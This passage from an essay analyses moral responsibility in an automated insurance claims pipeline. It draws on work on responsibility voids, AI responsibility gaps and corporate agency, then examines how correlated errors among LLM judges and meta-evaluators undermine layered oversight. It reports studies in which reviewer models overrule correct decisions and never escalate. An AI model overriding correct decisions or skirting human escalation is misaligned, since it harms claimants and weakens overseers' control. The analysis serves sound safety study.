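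That reply suits elections better than claims. A checker who reports that the exclusion was not in force, when she believes it was, has put a false finding on file, and somebody may rely on it in the next case. If the checkers could talk to each other, she could instead have told the supervisor that all three wanted to pay. If they filled in their forms separately, none of them knew there was anything to report, and the person to question is whoever designed the form. The same applies to model judges that answer a list of questions, a format an analyst might well choose because the answers are easier to audit than a single verdict. Strategic voting is not a solution there, because no insurer would want its judges to misstate their findings to secure a result.

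### Which voting rules leave voids

In *The problem of no hands*, Duijf and Van De Putte (2021) accept Braham and van Hees's assumption and ask whether responsibility voids can still arise. They suppose that every possible vote is acceptable, that everyone knows how the procedure works, and that nobody knows anything about how the others will vote. A person escapes responsibility for a decision only if she avoided it as far as possible, meaning that no other vote would have avoided it in every situation where hers did and in some others too. A void occurs when everyone has avoided a decision as far as possible and the group reaches it anyway.

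On the insurer's form, a checker does as much as possible to avoid a refusal only by voting no on all three questions. A refusal requires at least two yes votes on each question, so somebody must have voted yes and there is no responsibility void. Duijf and Van De Putte prove that voids never arise when each criterion always counts in the same direction, as it does here, where a yes can only count towards a refusal. They also prove that when simple majorities settle each criterion, a rule without voids always makes a majority of the voters responsible, so at least two of the three checkers would be responsible for any refusal.

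A failure can be no individual's responsibility when the meaning of one answer depends on another. In one example, three experts advise a government on a farming policy. The policy should go ahead only if it creates no inequality among farmers and its effect on food supply matches what the country needs, whether that is a surplus or no surplus. If all three experts report that the policy would create a surplus nobody needs, the government rejects it, and none of them is responsible for the rejection. Denying that there would be a surplus would have helped the policy in some situations and hurt it in others, so no expert had another vote that was clearly better at avoiding a rejection.

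Three-way verdicts, which are common in claims handling, have the same weakness. Suppose the insurer refuses claims that meet all three grounds, pays those that meet none, and sends the rest for further enquiry. One more yes may move a claim into the middle category or out of it, so any vote a checker casts counts as doing as much as possible to avoid "further enquiry", and no checker can be responsible for that verdict. If a claim then waits four months while rain comes through the roof, nobody can be held responsible for the wait on the basis of the checkers' votes, so somebody has to be in charge of the queue.

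These results have limits. Duijf and Van De Putte exclude rules that require unanimity on a criterion, so the results don't settle what happens when each checker holds a veto. They may also apply less well to colleagues who have worked together for years and know a good deal about how the others will vote. More importantly for a pipeline, the results concern voters who can be responsible. If models cast the votes and cannot bear responsibility, even a rule that is immune to voids leaves no responsible person among the voters.

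### Why ruling out voids splits responsibility

When there is no responsibility void, responsibility is often fragmented, meaning that contributors are responsible for different features of one outcome. Braham and van Hees describe a department that must appoint Ben, Alice or Charlie. Ben and Alice are social choice theorists, who study voting rules mathematically, and Charlie is an econometrician. The votes tie three ways, and the chair's vote for Ben breaks the tie. The member who voted for Alice helped to create the tie, and is responsible for the appointment of a social choice theorist because a vote for Charlie would have made that less likely. But that member is not responsible for the appointment of a man, since voting for Alice was the best way to prevent it. The member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the appointment of a man, but not for the appointment of a social choice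 theorist. Only the chair is responsible for both features.

Braham and van Hees prove that every complete and uniform procedure has a dictator. The theorem covers any procedure in which a fixed set of people each choose one of finitely many actions and the combination determines one of at least three outcomes. A procedure is *complete* if it never produces a void, so that every feature of every possible outcome has somebody responsible for it. It is *uniform* if it avoids fragmentation, so that everyone who is responsible for anything is responsible for exactly the same features. A *dictator* is a person who can force any of the outcomes whatever the others do.

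Braham and van Hees assume in their proof that people are autonomous, know the relevant facts, and have only reasonable alternatives. Avoidance potential again determines which of the people who caused a feature are responsible for it, but each combination of the others' actions is now weighted by how likely the person thought it was. Any set of outcomes counts as a feature, even a trivial one, although the proof does not need all of them. They also assume that the action that does least to avoid a feature does most to avoid its opposite, and they leave open exactly when this holds.

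An example shows why the theorem is true. A panel with a complete and uniform procedure can pay a claim in full, pay half or refuse it. Someone does all she can to get the claim paid in full, but the panel refuses it. She cannot be responsible for its not being paid in full, so the outcome has a feature for which she is not responsible. But completeness gives every feature a responsible person, and uniformity then makes anyone who is responsible for one feature responsible for all of them. She is therefore responsible for nothing. The same is true of anyone who pushed for a losing option, so an outcome that nobody had pushed for would be a void, which completeness rules out.

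Braham and van Hees then show that a group that gets its way once, while everyone else pushes for something different, can get its way whatever the others do. Suppose the smallest group that can force full payment has several members, one of them called Ann. Ann pushes for half payment, the rest of her group for full payment, and everyone outside it for a refusal. The refusers cannot win, because they could then force a refusal even though the group can force full payment. Full payment cannot win either, because the rest of the group could then force it without Ann, and the group would not be the smallest. Half payment must therefore win, so Ann can force it alone.

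If Ann now pushes for full payment and everyone else pushes for a refusal, half payment would be a void, since nobody wants it. A refusal would give the others a power that conflicts with Ann's. So the outcome must be full payment, which means that Ann can force that alone too and that the smallest group had only one member. The same argument works for every outcome. Two people cannot have the power to force different outcomes, so one person can force them all.

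The theorem requires at least three outcomes, so it does not cover a panel that can only approve or reject. In that case, "approved" has no separate features for people to divide between them, and an ordinary majority vote is complete and uniform without a dictator. A whole pipeline has more than two outcomes, since the insurer may pay the claim, deny it without anyone reading it, or deny it and have a reviewer reverse the decision. The theorem guarantees only that some course of events will produce a void or fragmentation, so many ordinary claims may show neither.

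A dictator over the insurer's claims would be someone who could force the result of each one. Nobody could do that for 10,000 claims a day, and if somebody could, the other checks would be pointless. Designers who want to rule out voids must therefore accept that contributors will answer for different features of a failure. In the storm-damage denial, the analyst might answer for the judges having checked only for a cited clause, the manager for the sample size and for two approvals being enough, and the executive for the use of the system on home policies at all.

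Braham and van Hees see three drawbacks in this account. First, it is hard to compare people who are responsible for different things, and anyone who wants to shirk blame can dispute the comparison. Second, people who had equal influence may end up with unequal responsibility. Third, people can be responsible for outcomes that conflict with their values. In the 2000 American presidential election, most of those who voted for Ralph Nader in Florida and New Hampshire were far from George W. Bush politically. Yet on this account Nader's voters there are responsible for Bush's victory, because voting for Al Gore would have made it less likely.

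For a pipeline, the serious drawback is the difficulty of comparing contributions. The analyst and the manager never had equal influence, and Braham and van Hees accept fragmentation that merely reflects people's different roles. But people could argue indefinitely about whether the wording or the threshold mattered more, without any benefit to the claimant. Completeness offers some protection because it requires somebody to be responsible for the outcome in all its detail, as the hiring committee's chair is, but the insurer has no obvious equivalent of the chair.

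### The voids a pipeline invites

Besides normative voids, Braham and van Hees describe epistemic voids, in which everyone involved has a justified but false belief that leads them to assign zero probability to something that can happen. They could not have seen that another action would be safer, so none of them is responsible. Braham and van Hees once argued that such voids are rare enough in committees to ignore, but they concede that the argument is unconvincing in other settings.

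Failures that are no individual's responsibility seem likely in a pipeline. The analyst whose test claims never involved this exclusion had good reason to think that the judges' instructions worked, and masking may give a manager good reason to trust the task agent too much. Each belief can be reasonable given the evidence that person had, even though the pipeline as a whole has a gap.

But the definition is strict. It may fit the misreading of this one exclusion, which nobody had imagined, but it doesn't fit the insurer's wrongful denials in general. The judges and the meta-evaluator have miss rates well above zero, and a manager who knows those rates knows that some errors will get through. As with Thompson's oil well, whether one finds a responsible person depends on how one describes the failure, so there may be a void for this denial but not for the policy of accepting a certain number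 of denials like it.

Normative voids are less of a danger in a pipeline, though an insurer could create one by ordering its reviewers to answer only the questions on a form. A reviewer who sees that a denial is unjust, but finds no question that covers the reason, would have to break the rule to stop it. The insurer may want the rule for consistency, and can remove the void by adding a box for objections.

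Voids can also come from a failure to coordinate. Suppose two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. One goes to Grand Central Station and the other to Café Central. Braham and van Hees argue that neither is responsible for the missed meeting, because neither had a choice that made it less likely. Similarly, the analyst might tell the judges to concentrate on the facts of each claim while a colleague gives the meta-evaluator the same instruction, so that nothing checks the policy wording. But colleagues can usually check with each other, and a person can be responsible for not doing so or for not telling them to.

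### The dispute over AI responsibility gaps

All these voids could occur in an office without computers. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a void of their own. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) quotes his argument at length. Traditionally, a machine's manufacturer or operator is responsible for what it does. But a machine that learns may behave in ways that they cannot predict even in principle, so it would be unfair to hold them responsible. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap" that traditional concepts of responsibility cannot bridge.

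One of his examples, which Da Silva quotes, is a system that learns to recognise lung cancer cells in biopsy images. Its designers have made missed cancers very unlikely but have done much less to prevent false alarms, which can cost healthy people money and cause them distress.

The example also shows a weakness in the argument. The designers cannot predict which healthy patient will get a false alarm, but they decided to guard against one kind of error more than the other, and they can reasonably be asked to defend that decision. List accepts that gaps are possible but doubts that unpredictability alone excuses manufacturers and operators. Much like the designers, the manager who set the majority rule knows what kind of error to expect but not whom it will affect.

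The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has proposed a more exact definition. A responsibility gap exists if something that is only minimally an agent performs an action, nobody is responsible for it, and a person who had done the same would have been. The last condition rules out mistakes that anyone might have made. If the wording of a policy exclusion would have misled any careful claims handler, the problem is bad drafting, and the task agent's misreading creates no gap. A gap requires an error that a careful person would not have made and that the system's designers and operators had no reason to expect. Few errors would meet both conditions, because language models are widely known to make mistakes that people would not, which is a reason to test for them.

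Some philosophers deny that such gaps exist. Peter Königs, in Da Silva's summary, calls them a "philosophical mirage", arguing that no AI system is truly autonomous and that the harm comes from reckless or malicious developers or users. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar view by comparing modern systems with early automata and with mythical figures such as Talos and the Golem. In each case people delegate authority to an artificial agent, and the paper concludes that failures of AI are failures of governance, for which people and institutions are responsible. This is a sound rule of thumb, and it directs attention to decisions that somebody can change, but it cannot establish that someone was at fault every time. If the insurer's staff were careful, neither recklessness nor bad governance explains the denial.

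Daniel Tigard instead distinguishes several kinds of responsibility. Even when nobody deserves blame, he argues, other practices may meet the need, such as requiring someone to give reasons for what happened. The manager can explain the sampling rate to the claimant without being to blame for the loss. Da Silva objects that filling one gap may leave another open. He cites Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, who distinguish four gaps: a lack of anyone culpable, a loss of people's ability to understand and explain conduct, a lack of public reasons for decisions, and a failure of those who work with the technology to see how their own actions relate to it. Software that outputs reasons for its decisions might fill the third gap and still leave nobody culpable. The claimant wants to know why the insurer refused her, but she also wants money to repair the roof, which an explanation doesn't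 provide.

John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and thinks some are worth having when people face tragic choices, in which even the right decision does serious harm. People can deny that such choices exist, make them and bear the burden, or delegate them. He suggests that delegating them to a machine can be best, because a machine feels no anguish and may do the right thing where a person would hesitate. His argument could apply to an insurer that had to decide, after a hurricane, which of many deserving families to help first. It does little to justify a gap after the storm-damage denial, which involved no tragic choice because paying the claim was simply correct. An insurer that tolerates responsibility gaps for ordinary errors also has less reason to reduce those errors.

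Maximilian Kiener points out a difficulty with the idea that an executive could fill a responsibility gap by stepping forward. If the executive is to blame, there was never a gap, and if not, stepping forward cannot make the blame deserved. On his view, someone can still take responsibility after the event by apologising and accepting the consequences that a guilty person would have faced. A chief executive appointed the week after the failure could arrange the repairs, but it is less clear that she could apologise for a decision she had no part in.

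### Whether the organisation can bear it

Pettit's favourite example of a shortfall is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing nearly two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran it, but the courts identified no individual who was seriously enough at fault. Pettit would hold the company itself responsible.

List, who has developed this position with Pettit, warns that even if gaps in responsibility are undesirable, that doesn't show that a responsible group exists to fill them. If an unforeseeable crush of pedestrians injures people in a town centre and nobody did anything wrong, the crowd is not responsible either, because a crowd is not an agent. One first has to show that an organisation is the right kind of thing to hold responsible.

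For List an agent is anything that has representations of how the world is, has goals, and acts on its surroundings in pursuit of the goals in the light of the representations. Economists explain firms in these terms and political scientists explain states in the same way. List takes the fact that such explanations are indispensable as a provisional reason to believe that some groups really are agents. To be fit to be held responsible, an agent needs three more things:

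- the capacity to make judgements about right and wrong and to act on them;
- the information needed to assess its choices, or reasonable access to it;
- control over those choices.

The insurer is an agent on this account because it keeps records and forecasts, pursues profit, and pays or refuses claims accordingly. It controls the pipeline, since it could enlarge the sample or switch the models off. (A company that leased a sealed system it could not alter would have less control, though it would still have chosen to lease it.) The insurer may also have better access to information than any employee. Suppose the legal team knew that the insurer had reworded the exclusion in March, and the analyst knew that the judges only looked for a cited clause. Neither fact is alarming by itself, but the company had both and could have put them together. Pettit (2007), in *Responsibility Incorporated*,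 argues that members can have excuses that the corporation lacks, and ignorance of what a colleague knew looks like one of them.

Moral judgement is the least certain condition, because it depends on how the company is organised. Pettit, in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, bases his case on the claim that corporations are "conversable", meaning roughly that one can challenge them with reasons and get a response. An insurer with a complaints department is conversable in this sense if a well-founded complaint can lead to new instructions for the judges. It may fall short if complaints produce only polite letters and nobody has the authority to change the pipeline for being unfair. List wants regulators to license powerful organisations in high-stakes settings only once they show that they meet the conditions. This requirement may matter more as automation spreads, because an objection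 that would once have persuaded a claims handler now has no effect unless somebody changes a prompt or threshold in response.

Holding the company responsible does not necessarily excuse its members. List thinks that members share responsibility if they knowingly and voluntarily carried out the group's action, authorised it, or designed the organisation that produced it. At the insurer, the executive authorised the pipeline, and the manager and the analyst helped to design it. Software carried out the denial, so automation has removed the first of these three ways for a member to share responsibility. An aggrieved customer would normally look to blame the person who carried out the denial.

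Thompson objected that pursuing only the organisation treats all its members alike. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson 2014) adds that the problem of many hands makes failures harder to investigate and correct. A company can pay a fine from its general budget without ever finding out which instruction was wrong. This is a good argument against holding *only* organisations responsible, but it does not refute List's position. The insurer can owe the claimant an apology and a payment while the manager has to answer to the insurer for the sampling rate.

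den Hartogh (2009), in *Collective Criminal Responsibility*, presses Pettit from another side, with the charge that collective criminal responsibility is either unfair or redundant. If guilty people run the company, one can punish them, and a penalty for the company seems to add nothing. If they are innocent, the penalty still reaches innocent people, since the money comes from shareholders, staff or other customers. The charge of redundancy is weaker where responsibility is fragmented, because the members' separate faults may not add up to the whole harm. The charge of unfairness has some force against punishment, but much less against compensation. The insurer has kept money that it owed, and paying the claim takes nothing from its shareholders to which they were entitled.

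### Whether the models can bear it

List recognises that his argument for companies applies to AI systems too. A judge model has something like beliefs about the file and a goal set by its instructions, and it acts on both. It would be odd to rule it out as a responsible agent for being made of silicon, but not rule out a company for being made of contracts and departments. List describes companies as AI systems that run on social hardware. A model probably isn't conscious and so probably feels no guilt, but this doesn't disqualify it, because a company isn't conscious either. List treats consciousness as a condition for having moral rights of one's own, but not for responsibility. He also thinks a sufficiently autonomous system may act in ways for which its designers are not responsible, just as parents shape their children but are not responsible for everything those children do as adults.

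When List wrote this in 2021, he did not claim that any conversable AI system existed. Current language models can explain a decision, consider an objection and revise their answer, which makes his case considerably stronger. The task agent can now acknowledge its mistake in plain English when someone shows it the correct exclusion.

Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, argue that robots cannot be morally responsible because they are engineered and so lack the autonomy that responsibility requires. Better engineering would not answer this objection, because the robot would still be engineered. An insurer's automated judge, for example, gets its standards from a developer's training and an analyst's prompt. If it applies them faithfully and a failure results, the fault seems to lie with the standards and the people who chose them. Upbringing shapes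 people too, but adults can reject what their parents taught them, whereas the insurer would regard a judge that rejected its instructions as defective.

Hakli and Mäkelä turn the comparison with companies around and reject the responsibility of collectives as well as of robots. Anyone who wants to hold companies responsible but not models needs a relevant difference between them. A plausible one is that a company is made up of people, who can understand a moral objection and change what the company does, whereas a model has no members. List answers that responsiveness to reasons is what counts, however it comes about. On that view, a judge model would qualify if it responded to reasons reliably, but a single acknowledgement of error is weak evidence that it does.

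Even if a model could be responsible in principle, it is hard to see what holding the insurer's judges responsible would involve. If the three judges are copies of one model with the same instructions, it is unclear whether they would be three culprits or one, or whether an updated version would inherit the blame. Da Silva notes that an AI system that cannot hold money cannot pay compensation. The insurer could retrain or replace the judges, but it should do that with any faulty component, whether or not the component is to blame. If *Uncovering the gap* is right to reduce the responsibility gap to the problem of many hands or to collective agency, there is also no need for a further culprit.

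Blaming the models also risks letting companies escape the consequences of a harmful decision because "the algorithm did it", which List wants to prevent. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or somebody has formally accepted responsibility for them. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, replies that demanding moral AI is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking a system's quality. He also argues that a transfer of responsibility can fill a gap only if there are independent grounds for holding the group that accepts it responsible. An insurer with assets, records and a working complaints process can meaningfully promise to answer for its judges, whereas a shell company with no money could make the same promise and be unable to pay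 for the claimant's roof.

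## Does each added layer of checking make failure less likely?

An insurer that promises to answer for its judges will have to pay for their mistakes, so it needs a rough idea of how many to expect. The usual way to reduce the number is to add another check. How much this helps depends mainly on whether the checks fail on the same claims, and also on what a checker may do to a decision that was already correct.

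### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known picture of layered checking comes from James Reason, a British psychologist who studied industrial accidents. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) describes hazardous systems as having many layers of defence, such as alarms, procedures and trained staff. Each layer has weaknesses, like the holes in a slice of Swiss cheese, except that these holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one layer usually does no harm because another layer stops the hazard. An accident happens when the holes in many layers briefly line up.

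Reason traces the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the machinery, such as a nurse who misreads a label. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, managers and procedure writers, and can lie dormant for years. Reason stresses that these decisions need not have been mistakes. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, cites an analysis of 180 significant events at nuclear power plants, in which operators had initiated only about 8% of the 387 root causes.

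Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, trace the drawing to a pub in 1987, where the nuclear engineer John Wreathall sketched overlapping planes on a napkin and Reason added the holes. The planes came from "defence in depth", the nuclear industry's practice of putting several safeguards between a fault and a disaster.

In the storm-damage denial, the task agent's misreading of the exclusion corresponds to an active failure, although no person committed it. The judges' instructions, the majority rule and the 2% sample are latent conditions. The holes in these automated checks are more fixed than those in human ones. A judge model with fixed instructions will tend to miss the same kind of error every time, whereas a tired nurse may miss an error on Monday and catch the same one on Tuesday. Similar claims therefore keep getting through until somebody changes the model or the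 prompt.

### How many wrongful denials get through

The insurer's task agent wrongly denies 500 claims a day, and each of the three judges misses 20% of them. If the judges err independently, all three miss a given wrongful denial with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, and exactly two miss it with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096. The majority therefore approves 10.4% of the wrongful denials, or 52 a day. The meta-evaluator catches half of those, and the other 26 go out.

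If the judges always miss the same claims, three of them are no better than one. They approve 100 wrongful denials, and the meta-evaluator catches half of them, leaving 50. The real number may be higher, because the insurer probably measured the meta-evaluator's 50% miss rate on an ordinary mix of wrongful denials, but in practice it receives only the ones the judges missed. If the feature of the claim that made the judges miss the error has the same effect on the meta-evaluator, the insurer issues all 100.

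The insurer could therefore release from 26 to 100 wrongful denials a day without any change in how well each checker performs when tested on its own. The 2% sample would pick up about one every two days in the best case and two a day in the worst.

Real panels fall somewhere in between. Suppose that on 39.1% of wrongful denials the judges act as one, so that they either all catch the error or all miss it, and that on the rest they err independently. The correlation between any two judges' errors is then 0.391, on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means that they always fail together. (The figure comes from an experiment described below.) The number of wrongful denials that the panel approves each day would be:

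| Panel | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.391 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Three judges, majority decides | 52 | 71 | 100 |
| Nine judges, majority decides | 10 | 45 | 100 |
| Three judges, any one can block | 4 | 42 | 100 |

If the judges are independent, going from three to nine removes four fifths of the remaining errors. At a correlation of 0.391, it removes little more than a third, and adding more judges would never bring the total below 39, because every judge misses those 39 wrongful denials. If the meta-evaluator also misses them, and catches half of the other 32 that get past three judges, about 55 wrongful denials go out each day.

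If each judge has a veto and the judges' errors are assumed to be independent, only 4 wrongful denials get through. At the higher correlation, 42 do. Vetoes increase the number of contributors who could have stopped a denial, which is how Mohsen and Naumov measure oversight, but adding vetoes doesn't help catch an error that none of the judges can see.

### How often judges make the same mistakes

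Engineers ran into this problem long before language models existed. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested a way to guard against bugs, in which separate programmers write the same program and the versions vote on the answer. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for deciding whether to launch an interceptor missile, and Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million inputs. Most versions were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than independent errors would have produced, and eight failed together on two inputs. Programmers working separately had trouble with the same parts of the problem.

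Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the same effect in nine language models from seven families, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled every pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of them. Kohli then calculated how strongly the errors of each pair of judges were correlated and applied a formula from survey statistics:

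effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If *ρ* is 0, the panel has *n* effective votes, and if *ρ* is 1, it has one. The average correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Adding more judges can't raise the result above 1/*ρ*, which is about 2.6 here. Five judges provided 1.96 effective votes, so the last four added only 0.22. With the same correlation, the insurer's panel of three would have 1.68 effective votes.

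Kohli repeated the test with two other sets of sentences, different prompts, a different sampling temperature and a task in which the judges chose the better of two answers. The panel had between 1.94 and 2.48 effective votes every time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

If the nine judges had erred independently at the same individual rates, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was actually right 72% of the time, no better than the best single judge. On the two other sets of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, so a meta-evaluator that treats three approvals as near-proof will give them far too much weight.

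Using judges from different companies didn't solve the problem. Models from the same family had only slightly more similar errors than models from different families, and the pair with the most similar errors was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the original nine judges had.

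An insurer shouldn't simply adopt Kohli's 0.391. People disagreed a lot on a third of the items, so some of the "errors" were really minority opinions. But on 179 easier items, where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. Sorting sentence pairs is also very different from reading a claim file, and newer models may fail on different things. The insurer can run the same test on its own judges if it has claims with known answers. Kohli's estimates stabilized after about 200 items.

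Other studies suggest that the problem isn't limited to this panel. Kohli cites 2025 work by Elliot Kim and colleagues, who compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one benchmark, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Shashwat Goel and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike* (2025), found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. If the judge and the task agent in a pipeline are similar models, the judge will therefore tend to score highly the decisions it should reject. Both groups also found that more capable models made more similar errors. If so, better judges will make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those that remain will get past the whole panel.

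Pat Verga and colleagues found in 2024 that panels of smaller, varied models outperformed a single large judge on six datasets. Kohli replies that they compared their panels with the average judge, which a panel beats easily, and that the best judge is a harder test. This objection matters less in practice, because an insurer can't tell which judge is best without a set of claims whose correct answers it knows. Until it has one, a panel at least protects it from relying on the worst judge.

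Better ways of combining the judges' votes help somewhat, but they cannot recover an objection that no judge raised. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and using a standard statistical method that estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes. At best, these closed 11% of the gap between the panel and an independent one. A method that also accounted for the correlations closed 21% on one task but did worse than simple voting on another. Kohli also cites a method by Jitian Zhao and colleagues that models what the judges have in common and reduces errors in combining their ratings by up to 25%.

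Adding people may help more than adding models. Kohli estimates that panels of ten human annotators would have had 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the same material, roughly twice as many as the nine models. The estimate assumes that people judge separately. But a reviewer in a pipeline usually knows that other checkers have already approved the decision, and may check less carefully as a result.

Even judges with different weaknesses will fail together if they depend on the same faulty information. Azevedo models a workflow in which several checks draw on one upstream source and feed into a single gate. When the source fails, quality at the gate drops by 29%. In a claims pipeline, the source might be a database of policy wordings. If it still contains last year's exclusion, a judge from any developer will confirm that a refusal based on it matches the policy. The insurer would do better to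 give one judge separate access to the signed policy than to buy a fourth judge that reads the same database.

### Checkers that spoil correct decisions

The calculations so far assume that an extra layer only stops wrongful denials, so it may not help but can't do harm. Real checkers also review correct decisions and can replace them with wrong ones.

In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) tested two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, as reviewers of proposed decisions. Each task offered seven policies for a group of people with different preferences. The correct policy was the one closest to the whole group's wishes among those that stayed close enough to the wishes of one protected person. Ali gave the reviewing model proposals already known to be right or wrong. When the reviewer's recommendation automatically became the final decision, each model replaced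 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones.

Ali then applied a narrower rule to the same reviews. The reviewer could overrule a proposal only by filling in a record showing that the proposal broke the rule about the protected person and that the replacement did not. Ordinary software checked the record against the data. All 96 correct proposals were now kept, and the reviewers still repaired the rule-breaking ones just as well. However, they could no longer improve a proposal that obeyed the rule but wasn't the best available. This loss was small in these tasks, because the reviewers had made only two such improvements in one case and six in the other. It was much larger in a second set of tasks, about choosing public projects within a budget, where the narrower rule cut the share of acceptable but suboptimal proposals that ended up as the best choice by 51 percentage points for Qwen and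 87.5 for Mistral.

Ali also tested whether the wording of the question was to blame, since asking a reviewer for a recommendation invites it to change something. In this test, the reviewer could explicitly keep the proposal, replace it or escalate it. Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals, but also 19 of the 48 that broke the rule. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse ones. Neither model ever escalated, so an insurer can't assume that giving a reviewer the option to escalate will send the hard cases to a person.

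These are small models working on artificial tables, and in the main tests Ali chose the mix of right and wrong proposals. When Qwen reviewed its own proposals, it corrected two wrong ones and spoiled seven correct ones. Mistral corrected six of its own and spoiled four. Stronger reviewers would presumably do less damage, but even a low rate of damage can outweigh the benefit when most decisions are already correct. Suppose 2,000 correct refusals also reach the insurer's meta-evaluator each day. It catches 26 wrongful denials if the judges err independently. If it turned 2% of the correct refusals into payments, it would create 40 new errors.

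Those 40 errors would cost the insurer money without harming any claimant, because the insurer would be paying claims it didn't owe. A meta-evaluator that could also turn payments into denials could harm claimants. The insurer could let the meta-evaluator reverse denials on its own but require a person to agree before it reverses a payment, or could make it quote the policy clause that the decision contradicts. Ali's results support the second option wherever software can check the quotation. Requiring a quotation would not help a claimant whose case depends on a judgement, such as whether a roof was in reasonable repair before the storm.

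A checker's verdict can also depend on what else it sees. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had six judge models rate the same answers with and without comments on the question from six invented people. The comments raised Mistral-7B's ratings when the commenters were right and lowered them when they were wrong, but had the opposite effect on four other models, including GPT-4o. A meta-evaluator that reads the judges' verdicts is in a similar position, so the insurer can't assume that it will defer to the judges or be sceptical of them until somebody tests that particular model.

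Guerra and colleagues suggest having a judge rate an answer without the surrounding discussion, then reporting whether adding the discussion changes the rating. In a pipeline, the meta-evaluator could record its verdict on the claim before receiving the panel's. This requires one more model call and gives the insurer the data it needs to measure how often the two layers fail on the same claim.

The answer key mattered even more than the comments. The four open-weight judges gave known-correct answers a high rating 73.3% of the time without the key and 97.5% of the time with it. They also rated known-wrong answers lower when they had the key. An insurer has no answer key for live claims, but it has the current wording of its policies. The judges who approved the storm-damage refusal had instructions to check that it cited a clause. Giving them the text of that clause might have helped more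 than any change to the number of judges.

### The critics of the Swiss cheese model

Safety researchers have objected to Reason's Swiss cheese model for decades. Some of their objections apply more strongly to automated pipelines than to the nuclear plants and hospitals for which he developed it, and others hardly apply to pipelines.

The most important objection is that the layers interact. Larouzee and Le Coze quote Leveson, who ran the experiment with the 27 programs, complaining that the model assumes the barriers are independent. She also calls it a version of the domino model, a 1930s theory of accidents in which each event triggers the next. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* likewise classes both as "chain-of-event" models.

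Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, shows that it is wrong to compare barriers to dominoes. One falling domino is enough to knock down the next, but when one barrier fails, the next normally remains in place to stop the accident. Hopkins treats each failed barrier as a but-for cause, necessary for the accident but not sufficient. He concedes that barriers often depend on each other and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest, but says that this "is not the fault of the model".

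That may be fair to Reason, but it doesn't help a manager who has multiplied the judges' miss rates together because the slices in the diagram looked separate. Similar models reading the same file under the same analyst's instructions are about as far from independent as barriers can be. This objection applies to AI pipelines more directly than any of the others.

In physical systems, one failure can disable every backup at once. In July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the debris cut all three hydraulic systems that worked the controls, although each was a backup for the others. A safeguard can also cause an accident. In 1966, a metal plate fitted inside the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit as an extra precaution came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted.

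The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that redundancy can also backfire because managers who feel protected take bigger risks. An insurer might add a meta-evaluator, see fewer complaints, and extend the pipeline from spoiled-food claims to house-fire claims. The meta-evaluator would still catch half of the wrongful denials that reached it, but each one it missed would do far more harm.

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen wrote of the "fallacy" of defence in depth. In a system with many safeguards, a single fault often has no visible effect, so its operators don't learn that anything is wrong. Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, a summary of Rasmussen's 1997 paper of that name, explains how the defences then weaken under pressure to save money. Each small cut seems harmless because other layers still prevent an accident, until some ordinary variation sets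 one off. Removing that one cause only means that a different one will set off the accident later.

The insurer could easily do this to itself. Suppose somebody replaces one of the three judges with a cheaper model that misses 40% of wrongful denials instead of 20%. Even if the judges err independently, the panel now approves 84 wrongful denials a day instead of 52, and 42 go out instead of 26. But reviewers would only see the wrongful denials in their sample rise from one every two days to slightly less than one a day, while the monthly accounts would show a clear saving.

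Reason saw part of this problem, warning in his 1990 paper that elaborate defences make a system "opaque to those who control it". But his Swiss cheese drawing doesn't show this. Safeguard's *Pure reason* recalls that he once added a mouse nibbling at one of the slices, but argues that the cheese remained a static metaphor that couldn't show how defences wear away.

Larouzee and Le Coze summarise related criticisms from Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker. Hollnagel calls the model "complex linear" because it adds up unsafe acts and latent conditions along a line instead of showing how causes and effects influence each other. Dekker warns that people who think of a system as separate parts will try to perfect each part and neglect the whole.

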